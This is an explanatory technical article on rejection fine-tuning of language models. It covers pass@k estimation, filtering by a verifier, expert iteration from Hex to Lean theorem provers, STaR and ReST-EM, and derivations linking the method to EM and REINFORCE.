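# Rejection fine-tuning: training a language model only on its correct answers

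## What is rejection fine-tuning, and how is one round carried out?

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a way to improve a language model using text it has written. Developers give the model a set of problems whose answers a program can check, sample several attempts at each, discard the ones that fail, and train the model on the rest. No person has to write new solutions. The method got its name in 2023, in work on school arithmetic, and developers still use it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, describes using RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning.

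The method has several names. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced it as "rejection sampling fine-tuning" in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) call it "rejection fine-tuning" in *B-STAR*, and *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) uses "Rejected Fine-Tuning". RFT can also stand for "reinforcement fine-tuning" or "reinforced fine-tuning", which usually mean training with a full reinforcement learning algorithm, so the abbreviation alone does not identify the method.

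### The basic terms

A language model continues a text, the prompt, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw from these probabilities picks the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a finished response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response to the prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

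A verifier is a program or model that marks a response correct or incorrect. For arithmetic, it can compare the final number with a known answer. For code, it can run tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) did this with 164 hand-written Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. The binary reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

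The pass rate $p$ of a prompt is the probability that one sampled response is correct. It varies widely between prompts. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which their largest Codex model, a GPT model trained further on public code, had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, which for a single prompt is $1-(1-p)^k$. For the hardest of the three problems, pass@1 is 0.5 percent and pass@100 is about 39 percent. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the whole problem set with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100 samples each.

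In practice nobody knows $p$ and has to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. If $c$ out of $n$ samples are correct, the estimator of Chen and colleagues is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct response. They use it because putting the observed pass rate $c/n$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a biased estimate.

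Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of given responses, usually ones written by people. RFT applies the same training step to responses that the policy produced and the verifier passed. It therefore depends on the gap between pass@1 and pass@k, which means the policy must be able to produce correct answers that it does not yet produce reliably.

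### The round, step by step

1. Choose prompts that come with a known answer or a set of tests. Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, notes that the simplest choice is to reuse the prompts of an earlier SFT stage, at some risk of overfitting.
2. Sample $n$ responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Run the verifier on every response.
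4. Discard every response with reward 0. A prompt with no correct response drops out of the round.
5. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates from what remains, and if necessary limit the number of responses per prompt.
6. Fine-tune on the remaining pairs of prompt and response.

Leaving step 5 aside, the whole procedure fits into one loss function, which training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_{ij}) \, \log \pi_\theta(y_{ij} \mid x_i).$$

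Here $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th response to the $i$-th prompt. Without the factor $r$, this would be the SFT loss on all samples. Because $r$ is 0 for a wrong response and 1 for a correct one, only the correct responses contribute to the loss. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) uses the same expression, written as an average to maximise, for a method that repeats the round several times. It describes RFT as a single pass of that method.

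Step 6 does not specify which parameters to start from. Yuan and colleagues go back to the pretrained model and train it on the new data, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes the same choice. Other developers continue training the model that produced the samples.

Suppose a prompt asks how much twelve pens cost if three pens cost 2 euros. The correct answer is 8. Half of the time, the policy begins with a division (12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs) and then reaches 8 with probability 0.4. The other half of the time, it begins with a multiplication (12 × 2 = 24). It usually stops there and gives the wrong answer 24, but with probability 0.1 it goes on to divide by 3 and reaches 8. The pass rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. For simplicity, assume that each correct route has only one wording. Response A, the correct response that divides first, then has probability 0.20, and response B, the correct response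 that multiplies first, has probability 0.05.

Eight samples contain two correct responses on average. If these are A once and B once, the terms for the six wrong responses drop out of the loss, and the prompt contributes −(ln 0.20 + ln 0.05) = 1.61 + 3.00 = 4.61. If a few training steps raise A to 0.30 and B to 0.10, this contribution falls to 1.20 + 2.30 = 3.50, and the pass rate rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Because probabilities sum to 1, the combined probability of all wrong responses falls from 0.75 to 0.60, even though none of them entered the loss. Which wrong responses lose probability depends on how the network generalises. With probability 0.75⁸, about 10 percent, all eight samples are wrong and the prompt contributes nothing to the round.

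### What the accepted samples are draws from

The name comes from rejection sampling, a technique in computational statistics for sampling from a target distribution that is hard to sample directly. It uses a proposal distribution that is easy to sample and a constant $M$ such that the target never exceeds $M$ times the proposal. The method draws $y$ from the proposal and accepts it with probability target$(y)$ / ($M$ × proposal$(y)$), so the accepted draws follow the target exactly. Lambert explains that in the version for language models, the current model is the proposal and the target is some notion of high-quality responses.

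With a binary reward this is more than an analogy. Take as the target the policy's own distribution over responses, restricted to correct ones and rescaled to sum to 1:

$$\pi_+(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{p}.$$

This is the success-conditioned distribution. Its ratio to the proposal $\pi$ is $r/p$, which never exceeds $1/p$, so we can set $M = 1/p$. The acceptance probability is then $r$, which means the sampler accepts every correct response and rejects every wrong one. The filter in step 4 is therefore a rejection sampler, and every response it accepts is an exact draw from $\pi_+$. Each accepted response takes $1/p$ draws on average, which is four in the pens example. In that example, the target gives A a probability of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2.

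Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, applies the same idea to each token. The target probability of a next token is its probability under the original policy, given the text so far and that the response will succeed. By Bayes' rule, this equals the original probability times the chance of success after that token, divided by the chance of success before it. In the pens example, the probability of opening with division rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 0.8. So training raises the probability of a promising first step even though the verifier checks only the last line.

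Russo also shows that $\pi_+$ minimises the SFT loss on successful responses, and that text generation avoids a problem that arises when the environment responds randomly to actions. In such environments, some runs succeed by luck, and a policy that copies their actions may still fail. Appending a token to a text is deterministic, so a model that matches $\pi_+$ at every token also matches it over whole responses.

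A model that matched this target exactly would have a pass rate of 1 on every training prompt that the policy can solve at all. No actual round achieves this, or is meant to. A handful of samples gives a poor picture of $\pi_+$. In the pens example, two accepted responses are both A with probability 0.64, one of each with probability 0.32, and both B with probability 0.04. The same parameters also have to work for thousands of prompts at once, and the model is ultimately tested on problems outside the training set. Russo says that his equalities describe exact success conditioning and leave the effects of finite data and imperfect fitting mostly open.

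Practitioners often give up this exactness on purpose by removing duplicates. A and B then each appear once, however many samples are drawn, so the training target changes from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5. This shifts weight from the common route to the rarer one. The 2023 experiment was largely a test of whether that helps.

### The experiment that named the method

Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba's DAMO Academy used GSM8K, a dataset of arithmetic word problems that includes 7,473 training problems, each with a human-written solution. They first fine-tuned LLaMA and LLaMA 2 models on these solutions. They then sampled 100 responses per training problem from each fine-tuned model and discarded any response that had a wrong final answer or a calculation that failed when rechecked in Python.

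The next step was to remove duplicates. Every solution in this format contains a list of equations, and two responses with the same list counted as the same reasoning path. Order mattered, so 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 counted as different, because the model was meant to learn that such orders are interchangeable. When several responses had the same list, the procedure kept one, preferring wording that differed greatly from the other paths already in the set. The remaining responses were added to the human solutions, and the pretrained model was then trained on the combined set. For most models, this set had about 47,000 examples, compared with the 7,400 used for SFT.

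| Model | SFT accuracy (%) | RFT accuracy (%) | Correct responses per problem, of 100 | Distinct paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The scores are out of date (the same paper lists GPT-4 at 92.0 on this benchmark), but the comparison between the last two columns is still useful. The four smaller models gained about five to six points each. The 33B model produced by far the most correct responses but gained nothing, and its correct responses mostly repeated the same few paths. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, saying the model had come close to memorising the human solutions to the training problems. At a higher sampling temperature, its count of correct responses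 fell to 82.4 and its distinct paths rose to 4.77, but sampling from such a large model was slow and they did not search further for a setting that would help.

Training on about 400,000 examples with duplicates left in gave lower accuracy than training on the deduplicated set for three of the four smaller models. LLaMA 7B was the exception, with an accuracy of 43.6. Drawing more samples per problem improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. For LLaMA 7B, three samples per problem gave 1.44 distinct paths and an accuracy of 39.0, while a hundred gave 5.25 paths and 41.7.

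The third result came from pooling the correct responses of the four smaller models, which raised the count to 12.84 distinct paths per problem. LLaMA 7B trained on the pool reached 49.3. Variety may not explain all of that jump, since the pool also let a weak model learn from stronger ones, and LLaMA 2 13B, the strongest contributor, scored only 0.6 points higher with the pool than with its own samples. The 33B model's rise to 56.5 is harder to explain without variety, because the pooled responses came from weaker models and its own responses had not improved its score. But that gain is 1.9 points on a test set of 1,319 problems, where the sampling error of a single score near 50 percent is about 1.4 points. At 65B and 70B, the pool brought no improvement over SFT.

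The method used far less compute than pretraining. For a 7B model, sampling took about 10 GPU-hours and training on the largest pooled set took about 9, while pretraining LLaMA 7B took 82,000.

### Temperature, sample count and caps

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model computes a score for every token, and the sampler divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when there are many attempts, as in RFT. Yuan and colleagues sampled at 0.7. Zeng and colleagues used 1.0 in their baseline runs, and when they let the temperature adapt during training, it rose from 0.5 at the start, when correct answers were scarce,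 to 1.1 later. At any temperature other than 1, the accepted responses are exact draws from the sharpened or flattened policy conditioned on success, rather than from the original policy conditioned on success.

A larger sample count $n$ takes more computation but covers more prompts, since a prompt contributes to the round with probability pass@n. A prompt with a pass rate of 1/4 contributes 68 percent of the time with four samples and 90 percent of the time with eight. If the pass rate is 1/100, the chance is 4 percent with four samples and 63 percent with a hundred. Published sample counts vary widely. *LightReasoner* (2025) describes a baseline with one sample per GSM8K problem, which left between 4,000 and 7,000 problems to train on, depending on the model. *Aryabhata* (2025), on a model for an Indian engineering entrance exam, reports four samples per question. For 31,470 questions,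 none of the four responses was correct, and these questions were used only in a later stage of reinforcement learning, not in fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues drew 32 or 64 samples per problem.

A large $n$ also creates an imbalance between prompts. Out of a hundred samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 yields about ninety accepted responses and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 yields about two, so the easy prompt counts 45 times as much in a plain sum over responses. Capping the number of accepted responses per prompt reduces this imbalance, and Singh and colleagues also applied such a cap. The strictest cap keeps one response per prompt. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* describes picking it uniformly at random from the correct responses. Unlike removing duplicates, this ensures that the selected response is still an exact draw from the success-conditioned distribution.

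### Best-of-n selection

For many tasks, no program can check the answer. Whether a reply to a personal question is helpful, for example, is a matter of judgement. For such tasks, developers train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score and usually learns from human comparisons between pairs of responses. The scores have no natural cutoff between correct and incorrect, so developers commonly keep the highest-scoring of the $n$ responses to each prompt and train the language model on it.

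In *RAFT* (short for "reward ranked fine-tuning"), Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) sample several responses to each prompt in a batch, score them, and fine-tune the current model on the top response to each prompt. They then repeat the process with a new batch. Because only the ranking within a prompt matters, adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt does not change which response is chosen. This is useful with reward models whose scale drifts from one prompt to the next.

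Increasing $n$ in best-of-n selection changes the target distribution, whereas increasing it when filtering with a verifier gives more draws from the same target. The response selected by best-of-n is in the top tenth of the policy's own output, as ranked by the reward model, with probability $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 57 percent for $n = 8$ and 97 percent for $n = 32$. A larger $n$ therefore selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates by mistake.

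Another difference is that every prompt contributes a response, even if all its responses are poor. A minimum score solves this. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes one for a recommender system. Each rationale is scored by how much it improves the prediction of the right item, and the best rationale is kept only if its score is positive. A separate teacher model writes the rationales, so the procedure uses RFT's selection rule but is not self-training.

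Another option is to select the best responses across the whole batch instead of the best response to each prompt. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response to each prompt includes one from the fifth prompt that scored only 0.6. Taking the five best responses overall drops the fifth prompt and keeps two responses to the third, whose second-best response scored 0.7. This raises the average score but covers fewer prompts. Lambert distinguishes both methods from best-of-n sampling, in which a deployed system generates and scores several responses and returns the best to the user without changing the model's parameters.

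How well any of these rules works depends on the scorer. Chen and colleagues showed how much the scorer can matter when selecting answers at the time of use, rather than for training. One version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of their problems with a single sample. With a hundred samples, it solved 44.5 percent when they chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model itself, and 77.5 percent when they chose one that passed the tests. For 33 percent of the problems, the samples included a correct program but selecting by log-probability gave an incorrect one. To check the scorer's effect in training, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second model on the same number of randomly chosen responses. If the model trained on the selected responses does no better than this one, the reward model is adding nothing.

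## How is it related to expert iteration?

Rejection fine-tuning is a single round of expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method that researchers first developed for board games. Developers carry out further rounds by sampling from the newly trained model, filtering the samples and training again. In each round, a slow procedure (the expert) uses the current policy to reach better decisions than the policy makes alone, and the policy (the apprentice) then learns to imitate those decisions. The improved policy makes the next expert stronger.

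### Tree search as the expert

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method and tested it on Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The apprentice was a neural network that gives every legal move a probability. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position, spends more simulations on moves that have done well so far, and finally plays the move it has explored most. One round went as follows:

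1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, using 10,000 simulations per move.
3. A network trains to predict the expert's choices.
4. The search uses the new network as a guide in the next round.

In step 4, each move $a$ in position $s$ receives a bonus proportional to $\hat\pi(a \mid s)/(n(s,a)+1)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the apprentice's probability for the move and $n$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus steers early simulations towards moves the apprentice rates as more probable. It fades as the count grows, so the search can still settle on a different move. A guided search beat the unguided one in 97 percent of games, while doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56 percent.

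The training target also affected playing strength. One network learned to predict only the expert's move, and another learned to predict the share of the simulations each move received. Both predicted the expert's move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57 percent of games against the first. Training penalized the second network only slightly for confusing two moves of similar strength, so it could focus on the decisions that mattered.

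Starting from the same network, expert iteration produced stronger players faster than REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the network directly on the results of its own games. The final agent won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3 percent when MoHex used 100,000. Later apprentices, playing without search, also outperformed experts from earlier in training, so the network had learned skill that originally required a search.

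The best-known case of expert iteration is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned without human games and surpassed the earlier AlphaGo. Anthony and colleagues describe it as an independently developed version of the same algorithm, trained with about 100,000 times as much computation. AlphaGo Zero replaced its expert only when the new one beat the old one. It also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search could try any move, even one with a low probability.

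### A filter as the expert

In RFT, the expert is the language model plus the filter, and supervised fine-tuning is the imitation step. If the filter is accurate, the accepted responses are better training examples than the model's ordinary output. The expert improves even though the filter stays the same, because each round samples from a better model.

This expert cannot find an answer that the model never samples, which is a serious limitation. A tree search tries individual steps and uses the results to choose what to try next. The Hex program, for example, tried every available move at least once at the start of a search. A filter only accepts or rejects finished responses. In the pens example, a third correct method would be to work out the price of one pen and multiply by twelve. If the model never begins that way, the filter has no such response to accept, though the model might still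 learn the method by generalising from other prompts.

Searching step by step has a larger advantage over sampling whole answers when the answers are long. Suppose a proof has ten steps, the model gets each step right half of the time, and a checker can identify each correct step immediately. Searching step by step then takes 20 attempted steps on average, while sampling whole proofs takes an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete attempts, because all ten steps have to be right at once. A real proof checker can reject an invalid step but can't determine whether a valid step helps complete the proof, so the search also needs a way to judge unfinished proofs.

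### Proof search with a language model

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, brought expert iteration to language models and kept its search. Their 774-million-parameter model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The model proposed possible next steps, and the search extended the most promising unfinished proof, chosen using the same model's learned estimate of how many steps remained. A single search could repeat this up to 512 times, with eight proposed steps each time.

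After each round, Polu and colleagues added the successful proofs to those from earlier rounds, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned the same base model on the combined set. They trained the model to write proof steps using only steps from successful proofs. The part of the model that estimated the remaining proof length also learned from dead ends visited during successful searches.

On about 25,000 statements from Lean's main mathematical library, eight rounds raised pass@1 on held-out statements from 56.3 to 62.6 percent. By the end, the model had generated more than 90 percent of its own training data. To prepare the model for miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, the group then added synthetic inequalities and 327 exercises they translated into Lean by hand. With 64 searches per problem, the score on the test half of miniF2F rose from 33.6 to 36.6 percent. This was a record at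 the time, but a small gain for a run that took about 2,000 days of computation on an A100 GPU.

### STaR and its hints

A month later, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to reasoning in ordinary language and dropped the search. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and included a few worked examples in the prompt to show it how to write out its reasoning before answering. The model produced one response per problem by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. Zelikman and colleagues kept the responses whose final answer was correct, fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them, and repeated the process until accuracy levelled off.

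Greedy decoding is deterministic, so a model that fails a problem will keep failing it until training changes the model. Wrong responses contribute nothing to that training, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. To avoid this, STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the response reaches the given answer, it joins the training data with the hint removed, as though the model had solved the problem unaided. STaR calls this "rationalization".

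A hint changes the distribution the samples come from, so the expert can produce responses that the model alone would hardly ever write. It also makes it easier to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A model told that the twelve pens cost 8 euros may correctly divide by three, or it may write an invalid calculation that happens to give 8. Singh and colleagues report that in their preliminary experiments, hints greatly increased the number of responses with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

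The benefit of hints depended on the task, as the following accuracies show.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

CommonsenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with five options each. With hints, the model came close to the 73.0 percent accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. On GSM8K, the hinted responses covered only 0.5 percent of the training problems, so they had little chance to help. Hints made the most difference in column addition with written-out steps. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent.

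### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues returned to random sampling. Their method, ReST-EM, draws many responses per problem at a temperature of 0.7, uses no hints, and trains only on responses the model wrote. They applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models on two training sets: 7,500 competition math problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS.

On MATH, test accuracy kept improving over three rounds, although most of the gain came in the first. On APPS, the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems continued to rise in both cases, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be more likely on APPS because the set is smaller. The larger PaLM 2 model gained 6.34 points on MATH and the smaller one 5.94, whereas larger models had lost the benefit in the 2023 RFT experiment on GSM8K.

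They also tested which parameters each round should start from. An earlier method called ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) continues from the last round's model, while ReST-EM returns to the pretrained model each round and trains it on the new samples. Accuracy was similar on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems described earlier, which neither version trained on. Restarting loses little here because the new samples reflect the skill gained in earlier rounds. It also prevents small distortions from building up in the parameters over several rounds.

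### The loop in recent theorem provers

Developers still use both kinds of expert. *Goedel-Prover* (2025) describes a plain filter. The current model writes 16 proofs for each of about 1.78 million Lean statements, the Lean compiler checks them, and one correct proof per statement, chosen at random, goes into the training set. The first batch of proofs comes from a stronger existing prover, and each later batch comes from the model trained in the previous round. Sampling took 384 GPU-hours per round and one pass of training took 48, so running the expert used most of the compute, as it had in Hex.

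BFS-Prover-V2, the system in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025), keeps the tree search and runs about 10 million searches per round. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) uses an expert between a filter and a search. When a proof fails, the prover gets the failed attempt and the compiler's error messages, and tries to repair the proof until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Repair lets the expert reach some proofs that the model would rarely write in one attempt, and the successful repairs become training data.

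| Method | Sampling in each round | Help with hard problems | Training starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony and colleagues | One search per position | Tree search | A newly initialised network |
| Polu and colleagues | One search per statement, eight for the hand-translated exercises | Tree search | The same base model |
| STaR | One greedy response per problem | Hints | The pretrained model |
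| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 random responses per problem | None | The pretrained model |
| *Goedel-Prover* | 16 random proofs per statement | None | The same base model |

The filter can also select for something besides correctness. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) reward a chain of reasoning for making the right answer more likely and subtract a penalty for every token. They sample four chains per question, keep those that score above the question's average, and retrain the original model on them. The policy learns to write shorter chains because the expert it imitates produces short ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method averaged 63.5 percent accuracy and 146 tokens per response, compared with 61.9 percent and 215 tokens for STaR.

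### Filtering and fitting as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues use expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with unobserved variables, to explain why repeating the round should help. EM alternates between an E-step, which works out a distribution over the unobserved variable under the current parameters, and an M-step, which adjusts the parameters to fit that distribution. Here the observed event is success, and the unobserved variable is the response that produced it.

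Take one prompt and write $p_\theta$ for its pass rate under parameters $\theta$. Let $q$ be any distribution over correct responses. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

$$\log p_\theta = \log \sum_y r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y) = \log \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Call the right-hand side $L(\theta, q)$. By the definition of the success-conditioned distribution $\pi_+$, the product $r\,\pi_\theta$ equals $p_\theta\,\pi_+$, so

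$$L(\theta, q) = \log p_\theta - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_+).$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $\pi_+$. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same.

The E-step holds $\theta$ fixed and maximizes $L$ over $q$, which gives $q = \pi_+$, the distribution the filter already samples from. The M-step holds $q$ fixed and maximizes $L$ over $\theta$. Because $r$ is 1 for every response that can be sampled from $q$, the only part of $L$ that depends on $\theta$ is $\sum_y q(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)$. Maximizing this sum is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses.

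After the E-step, $L$ equals the old log pass rate. The M-step raises $L$ or leaves it unchanged, and the new log pass rate is at least as large as $L$. An exact round therefore cannot lower the pass rate. In the pens example, $q$ gives response A a probability of 0.8 and response B a probability of 0.2, and $L$ starts at ln 0.25 = −1.386. Training raised A to 0.30 and B to 0.10, which gives

$$L = 0.8 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.8} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.2} = -0.923.$$

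The new pass rate must then be at least $e^{-0.923} = 0.397$. It is in fact 0.40.

With many prompts, the plain RFT loss weights each prompt in proportion to its pass rate, but a similar guarantee holds. The average pass rate over the training prompts cannot fall if the new parameters fit the accepted responses at least as well as the old ones did. In that case, $\sum p_{\text{old}} \log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$ is at least zero. Each term of this sum is at most $p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}$, since $\log z \le z - 1$, so these differences also sum to at least zero.

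The guarantee assumes unlimited samples and applies only to the training prompts, so the drop in test accuracy on APPS does not contradict it. Restarting from the pretrained model can also break the condition, because if training stops early, the restarted model may fit the accepted responses less well than the model that generated them.

### Why one round is not enough

If the model matched $\pi_+$ exactly after one round, its pass rate would be 1 on every solvable training prompt, so the derivation doesn't explain why further rounds could help.

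A second round helps partly because the expert draws a limited number of samples per prompt, and the second round draws them from a better policy. With eight samples, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.02 has a 15 percent chance of producing any correct response, while a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 has a 57 percent chance. Suppose a group of prompts starts at 0.02, and training on other, easier prompts after the first round raises their pass rate to 0.1. Over two rounds of eight samples, 63 percent of the group will have produced a correct response, compared with 28 percent if all sixteen samples had come from the original model.

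Polu and colleagues observed this effect on computer-generated inequalities with difficulty levels from 0 to 6. They supplied human proofs for 100 statements at level 1 and none for the harder levels. They compared the full loop with one that kept searching but never retrained the model. Only the full loop proved any of the 800 statements at level 6. It proved six, because the model had learned steps it needed from proofs of easier inequalities. Zelikman and colleagues saw the same progression in addition without hints, where the model generally performed poorly on sums of one length until it had learned the next shorter length.

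The fit is also only partial, because training stops before the model memorises the accepted responses. New prompts can be added between rounds. De Sabbata and colleagues began with 1,024 questions and added another 1,024 in each round until they had 4,096, so an already improved policy answered each new batch.

Singh and colleagues tested whether a larger first round could replace the later ones. They drew three times as many responses from the original PaLM 2 model on MATH and trained once, reaching 40.3 percent accuracy. The normal procedure reached 41.0 percent after two rounds and 41.9 after three. The additional rounds did better, as expected, but the difference is small and comes from single training runs. In another experiment in the same paper, they found slightly lower accuracy after training on 4,000 questions than on 2,000, and took this as a sign of variation between runs.

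Later rounds of expert iteration usually improve the model less. *OptProver* (2026), on a Lean prover for problems in mathematical optimisation, reports the largest gain in the first round and smaller gains after that. After the early rounds, the model reliably solves the easy and moderate problems, and the rest need longer proofs, in which a single error makes the whole proof fail. Repeated rounds can also make the model's answers less varied.

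A model may be too weak to start expert iteration. Zelikman and colleagues could not get GPT-2 to bootstrap even on addition. Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, had the same problem with an agent that uses laboratory software to answer questions about DNA. The untrained agent, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved 1 percent of the tasks, so a filter would have rejected nearly everything it produced. They first trained it to imitate 2,841 successful runs from a larger model, then switched to expert iteration once it could solve a reasonable share of the training tasks by itself. Imitation brought a large improvement, and expert iteration added another 14 percentage points. On a second task, answering questions from scientific papers, the untrained agent reached 30 percent. Imitation again brought most of the improvement, and expert iteration added only a little, for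 a final test accuracy of 72 percent.

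## In what sense is it reinforcement learning with a binary reward?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its expected reward. With a binary reward, the expected reward on a prompt is the pass rate, which RFT is also meant to raise. On fresh samples, the first gradient step of RFT points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. The methods differ from the second step onward because RFT keeps using the same samples after the model has changed.

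### The REINFORCE gradient

Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short derivation, which works as follows for a single prompt. The pass rate is the total probability of the correct responses:

$$p_\theta = \sum_y r(y)\,\pi_\theta(y).$$

The reward does not depend on the parameters, so the gradient of $p_\theta$ is $\sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$. This sum runs over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta = \nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, so $\nabla\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting this gives

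$$\nabla p_\theta = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. REINFORCE draws $n$ responses, computes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j r(y_j)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j)$, takes a small step in that direction and draws new responses. The reward only multiplies the gradient, so the verifier can be any program, even one that isn't differentiable.

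The vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning moves the parameters to make $y$ more probable. Davis and Recht observe that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning on the model's own outputs.

### The first step is the same

RFT minimises $-\sum_j r(y_j)\log\pi_\theta(y_j)$. A gradient step on this loss moves the parameters along $\sum_j r(y_j)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j)$, which is $n$ times the REINFORCE estimate. The factor $n$ only lengthens the step, so a smaller learning rate cancels it. Failed samples have weight zero in both sums, so a prompt whose samples all fail contributes nothing to either step.

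A three-parameter model illustrates this. It has one score for response A in the pens example, one for response B and one for all the wrong responses together, and their probabilities are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75. The gradient of a response's log-probability has one entry per score. The entry for the response's own score is 1 minus its probability, and each other entry is the negative of the corresponding probability. Response A contributes (0.80, −0.05, −0.75), and B contributes (−0.20, 0.95, −0.75). If eight samples contain A once and B once, RFT adds the two vectors and gets (0.60, 0.90, −1.50). REINFORCE divides that sum by eight and gets (0.075, 0.1125, −0.1875).

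Plain RFT matches REINFORCE when it starts from the model that generated the samples, samples at temperature 1 and keeps every correct response, including duplicates. Yuan and colleagues removed duplicates and restarted from the pretrained model, so even their first step was not a REINFORCE step. Dividing each prompt's sum by its number of correct responses changes how much each prompt counts. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) runs REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. On fresh samples, the expected update has the same direction as with rewards of 1 and 0, but each incorrect response has a negative weight.

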